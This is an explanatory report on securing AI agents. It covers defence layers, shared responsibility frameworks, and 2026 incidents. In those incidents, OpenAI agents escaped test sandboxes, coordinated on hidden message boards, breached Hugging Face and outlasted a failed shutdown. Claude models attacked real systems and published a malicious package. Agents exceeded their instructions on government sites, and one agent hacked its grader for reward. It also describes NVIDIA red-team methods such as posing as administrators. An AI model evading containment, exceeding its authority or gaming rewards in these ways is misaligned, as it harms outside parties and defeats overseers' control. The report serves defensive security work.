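Each new layer also gives attackers more software to target, and security layers tend to have unusual powers. The container that starts GitHub's tool servers can give commands to Docker, the program that manages the containers. An attacker who took over that container could probably start another one with full control of the virtual machine. GitHub also warns that its proxy for the model service does not reliably distinguish the agent from other code in the same container, so any program there may be able to use the model at the owner's expense.

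Layers that refuse requests when they break down make outages more common. As an illustration, suppose the agent needs six components, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently:

```
One component:    0.1% of a year        =  about 9 hours
Six components:   1 - 0.999^6 = 0.6%    =  about 52 hours
```

Wrong refusals also add up across layers, because any one layer can block legitimate work. In one of Yang's test runs, a single judge flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions. OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with ordinary work push people towards less supervised tools.

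Coding agents expect to find compilers and other programs on the machine, and many fail in an empty container. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent use the host's programs through read-only folders and hides selected locations, but then someone has to make sure that the list of hidden locations includes every sensitive folder.

A new layer is worth adding despite these drawbacks if it would still work when the existing ones fail. For the parser agent, a rule at the code host usually would, but a second model reading the same tool call often would not.

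### Who is responsible for each part?

The parser agent may depend on four companies: the developer's employer, an agent platform, a model provider and a cloud provider. OpenAI's guide divides the work by who runs the agent.

| Part | If the company runs the agent | If a platform runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | Model provider |
| Harness and sandbox | Company | Platform |
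| Physical servers and hypervisor | Cloud provider, if rented | Platform or its cloud provider |
| Stored credentials | Company | Platform protects them, company limits what they can do |
| Who may use the agent, and for what | Company | Company |
| Connectors on the company's own network | Company | Company |

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) starts from the principle that every component should have exactly one accountable party. In its example, a chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for the model's vulnerability to the attack, the cloud provider for isolation, the application's developer for access controls, and the company that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach. CoSAI expects that without this division, each party would blame the next.

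The principle is sensible, but the framework doesn't consistently follow it. Its summary table marks every layer of a customer-run system as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", which are mutually exclusive by its own definitions. The framework also makes the agent platform and the application's developer share accountability for the behaviour of highly autonomous agents. Two companies that copied these assignments into a contract could still disagree about who should have stopped a harmful tool call.

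The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) builds on an earlier framework that divides 247 control objectives among five roles. It adds an Agent Owner, who is accountable for everything the agent does and can't transfer that accountability. This makes clear whom to contact after an incident, but it doesn't give the owner access to the evidence, much of which may be in another company's systems. Google Cloud, for instance, makes customers of its agent platform responsible for monitoring their own applications for security incidents. A customer that notices a strange pull request still can't inspect the hypervisor underneath the agent.

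The gaps between components are the hardest part to assign. Each company can do its own job correctly in all of these cases:

- The cloud provider offers attestation, but the platform issues identities without asking for the result.
- The platform stops a task, but the code host keeps accepting a token that the task has already passed on.
- The company limits the agent to one repository in the harness, while the broker's token covers all of them.
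- Each company keeps a log, but the logs have no task number in common, so nobody can match an approval to the action that followed.

CoSAI observes that handoffs fail when nobody oversees the whole system. The Agent Owner could oversee it by assigning a named person to test each join regularly. For the first gap, that person could remove a test server's kernel from the list of approved versions, restart the server and check that the platform refuses to give the agent an identity. Each supplier's contract would have to allow such tests.

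## Where do deployed systems fail?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI had also restricted the test's network access and installed monitoring, and some staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

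### Three warnings

OpenAI meant each agent in the test to work alone and without the internet. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet. The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

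On 5 July, the security team opened an incident after heavy agent activity knocked out the service that hosted the board. The team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board. The tests then resumed. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

On 19 July, monitoring flagged unusual activity involving the service's credentials. This time OpenAI began stopping the tests, and a day later it linked the activity to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already discovered the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

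The warnings failed for different reasons. The leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were coordinating, so they repaired the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour. On 27 June, the responders knew that agents were behind the activity but let the test continue. A rule requiring staff to stop any run in which agents use a forbidden channel might have changed that decision, whereas a more sensitive alarm would not have.

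OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident.

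### A shared credential and a service with its own connection

Many of the sandboxes held the same read-only credential for an internal package service, from which agents could install software. A flaw in the service made it possible to gain administrator rights with this credential, so responders removed it from the sandboxes on 6 July. Because the credential was shared, an attack that worked for one agent worked for all the agents that had it. Separate identities would have made it easier to find the agents responsible and cut them off, though they would not have fixed the flaw.

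The package service also had its own internet connection, which it needed to download packages. Every sandbox met the rule "no direct internet access", but agents could still reach the internet by getting the service to send requests for them.

OpenAI emphasises that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) blames the design instead. He considers it a classic isolation failure to let every isolated agent reach a component that has network access. He points out that browser makers assume an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they build further defences to limit the damage.

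Horatau's criticism is more useful to other companies. The agents took control of the service through the unknown flaws, but OpenAI's design determined what they could do with it. An operator can't remove flaws it hasn't found, but it can limit a package service to a few package registries instead of letting it contact the whole internet.

Credentials made the damage worse for both Hugging Face and OpenAI. The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the public internet, including 14 that still worked and allowed changes to the users' accounts. Axios reports that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI. Some of these belonged to the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so an attacker who obtained them might have been able to interfere with the monitoring.

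The test encouraged the agents to look for other routes. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent broke into the testing system, copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward.

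### What OpenAI rebuilt

OpenAI's plan, published in August, assumes that an agent may take over any one sandbox, service or server. High-risk code from a model must now run in a virtual machine. Dinaburg's escapes are a reason not to rely on virtual machines alone. OpenAI also restricts network traffic separately at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster of servers, so an agent that breaks out of its virtual machine should still face the cluster's restrictions. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

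OpenAI no longer allows high-risk workloads to reach the internet, directly or through another service. A workload that needs web pages must get stored copies from a service that supplies them. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other supporting services these workloads can reach.

This addresses July's main weakness, but the web-page service deserves especially close testing. It is again a shared component, and OpenAI may allow some lower-risk workloads to fetch live pages through it. A flaw that let a high-risk workload do the same would reopen the old route.

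Networks also change after engineers test them. OpenAI warns that several harmless-looking changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a security gap. It is therefore building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems and check that the limits still work. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

The plan for stopping a run has two time limits. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after worrying activity reaches its monitors. For the most severe alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they are expected to pause the activity:

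```
30 minutes to alert + 30 minutes to decide = 1 hour
```

An hour is much better than several weeks, but an agent can still do a lot in an hour. OpenAI is developing tools to stop whole groups of tests at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

Automatic classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger systems that read its reasoning and actions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports OpenAI's estimate that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

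### September: a fast alarm and a failed shutdown

Despite these changes, another escape occurred on 20 September, when an agent in a training sandbox reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of website-name lookups. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

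The automatic shutdown then failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alarm. OpenAI had struggled in July to recognise what its agents were doing, but in September it knew almost at once and still couldn't stop the run promptly. A shutdown control needs its own regular tests on real workloads, because it may otherwise sit unused until it is needed.

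OpenAI considers the September escape less serious than the July one. It has blocked the route at two independent layers and will not restart the training run. Penalising this kind of escape during the model's training had not been enough to prevent it.

On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training, testing and tool use for its latest models, though ChatGPT and its public API stayed available. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to need further pauses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient.

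Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI had disclosed a separate problem in which its agents went beyond their instructions over the summer while collecting information from US government websites. In one case, agents found keys for a Department of Education data service, but they gathered only public information. In another, they posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. In its incident report, OpenAI links the pause to the escape of 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

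Network isolation would not suit agents that have to search public websites. For them, it is more practical to separate permission to read from permission to post, so that an agent gathering information can't publish it without approval.

Three days after the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

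### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured network let them connect. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) traces one incident to a test environment set up by an outside company.

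The oldest model recognised that the systems were real and continued its attack, while a newer research model stopped when it found evidence of this. Another model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The faulty test therefore exposed people who had no connection with Anthropic or its evaluator.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. This rate is a poor estimate of how often a Claude model would attack a real system it could reach, because the isolation may have worked in most of the runs. A better estimate would include only the runs with accidental internet access.

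Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

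| Incident | Layer that failed | First noticed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Network limits, through a supporting service | By an internal team, within days of the first internet access | From 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Network limits, through name lookups | By automatic monitoring, within 15 minutes | About 2 hours 45 minutes after the escape |
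| Anthropic, three incidents | Network limits, through wrong settings | In a later review of records | The runs had already ended |

In every row, the agent got out through a network path that the operator had overlooked or believed was closed. This fits Vercel's argument that the virtual machine is only half of a sandbox's protection. The September case also shows why operators should filter name lookups along with ordinary traffic, as Vercel's firewall does.

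Anthropic's mistake would be the easiest to prevent. Before each test, an ordinary program inside the sandbox could try to contact an outside server, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. This check would have caught plain internet access but probably not OpenAI's more indirect routes.

### Weaknesses in ordinary business agents

Most companies don't run hacking tests on unreleased models, so NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (30 July 2026) is a better guide to their problems. Over six months, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. Most of the agents were connected to a chat service.

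When the team managed to exploit an agent, it usually found the same four faults:

- People could use the agent without permission.
- The agent's tools could run any code.
- Nothing limited its outgoing network traffic.
- Its environment contained readable secrets.

The most common fault was missing access control. Several agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network, so any colleague could use that employee's access. This makes the agent a confused deputy even if no attacker has planted hostile text. NVIDIA recommends limiting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person giving the instruction. Agents that ignored unknown users were much harder for the team to attack.

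Limits on outgoing traffic also helped, because without a direct connection to the agent's computer, the testers had to work through the chat, which was slower and less reliable. They could still persuade agents to reveal secrets in their replies, so a company also has to keep secrets out of the agent's reach.

The most common defence NVIDIA's testers encountered was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky actions, sometimes with a second model as a judge. They got past both by posing as administrators, leading the agent on gradually over many messages, and requesting routine installations that ran the testers' code. Approved programs also often carried out the attack in HarnessSecurity-Bench. NVIDIA ranks eight controls roughly by importance, with access control first and the use of newer models last.

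NVIDIA doesn't give the number of agents it tested or the share that failed, so readers can't tell from its findings how common each fault is across companies. NVIDIA also makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends, though it names Docker and virtual machines as alternatives. The four faults are still a good checklist, because a company can look for each of them in its own agents.

In May 2026, someone used a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face to attack developers who download software from the site. The repository rose to first place on the site's list of trending projects and delivered an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and access tokens. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) puts its reach at 244,000 users, though some may not have run the malicious file. Hugging Face removed the repository after a report from HiddenLayer,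 a security company.

A fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face contained only a small loading script, which fetched malware from another server when it ran. A scan of the repository's files could therefore miss the malware. A valid signature would not have helped either, because developers trusted the wrong account. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* suggests that hosting sites should verify who may publish under a well-known organisation's name.

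A company can protect itself more dependably by opening new models and packages in a sandbox that holds no credentials and can connect only to a short list of permitted destinations. In such a sandbox, the script could not have downloaded the malware from an unlisted server, and there would have been no tokens to steal. On an ordinary developer's laptop, one infection can expose code repositories, cloud accounts and the credentials for publishing packages. An attacker could use the publishing credentials to infect the developer's own users.

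### The failures by layer

| Layer | What failed | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Agents went beyond their task, sometimes after recognising the problem | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Harness | Tests ran without the usual rules and reviewers, or the agent obeyed anyone | OpenAI in July, NVIDIA's assessment |
| Sandbox | The operating system had a publicly known flaw | OpenAI in July |
| Network | A shared service, name lookups or a wrong setting gave a way out | OpenAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA's assessment |
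| Identity and credentials | Workloads shared a credential, and agents could read secrets | OpenAI in July, NVIDIA's assessment |
| Software supply | Users trusted a false publisher or a malicious package | The fake repository, Anthropic's PyPI case |
| Monitoring and response | Staff did not act on warnings, or a shutdown failed | OpenAI in July and September |
| Hardware | No publicly reported failure in these cases | None |

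Several rows describe the same incident in July, when OpenAI's network, credentials and monitoring all failed. Stronger protection in any one of these areas might have limited the damage. Faults in the model row are the hardest for a customer to fix, since only the developer can retrain a closed model. A customer can correct most of the other faults with existing tools.

The hardware row is weak evidence that hardware is safe. An attacker who reads a server's memory from a layer below the harness leaves nothing in the harness's log, and a physical attack such as Battering RAM leaves no trace. But a prompt injection usually leaves the hostile text in the agent's records. Public cases will therefore overstate the share of failures that happen in software.

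Failures higher up can also go unnoticed. Two of the companies whose systems Claude entered didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报. A company attacked by a criminal's agent would not get such a warning from the agent's operator.

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, so the cluster of reports in one summer doesn't prove that escapes became more common. Laboratories also keep detailed records of their tests, while most businesses don't.

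The laboratory cases can't show how often ordinary products fail either. In July, OpenAI's models ran without the filters and reviewers that its customers' agents have, and Anthropic had turned off Claude's normal safeguards against hacking during its tests. These conditions make misbehaviour more likely than in daily use. They are still a fair test of the sandbox and the network limits, which are supposed to work even when the model misbehaves.

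### What experts would work on first

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. They interviewed participants, held a workshop and ranked the proposals separately by importance and cost-effectiveness.

| Proposal | Rank by importance | Rank by cost-effectiveness |
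|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter attacks on AI | 1 | Not in the top six |
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2 | 6 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 3 | Not in the top six |
| Confidential computing for key AI components | 4 | Not in the top six |
| Risk management framework for agents | 10 | 4 |
| Plans for responding to incidents | Not in the top ten | 3 |
| Study of AI systems that attack their own infrastructure | Not in the top ten | 5 |

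The high rank of incident sharing fits the events of July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were each investigating part of the same attack. The participants also thought response plans were good value, and OpenAI's failed shutdown supports that view. Confidential computing ranks fourth in importance, even though none of the incidents above involved a known hardware attack. It is meant to protect model weights and other valuable data. A single theft of these could do lasting harm, so the short record of public cases is a poor reason to dismiss the proposal.

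The rankings are informed opinions from a small group, and they don't measure how well any defence works. Some of the paper's contributors have a financial interest in its advice. Three work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI laboratories, and another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents. The paper discloses these interests. RAND, the research organisation that oversaw the paper's review, asked independent reviewers to look for bias in the method and recommendations.

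### Calls for a slowdown

Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for slower development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that companies do not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems, according to Beaumont. Axios reported at the start of September that both companies were slowing or pausing some work but neither was stopping.

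Delaying a model's release protects the public only if the company can contain it in the meantime. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in July.
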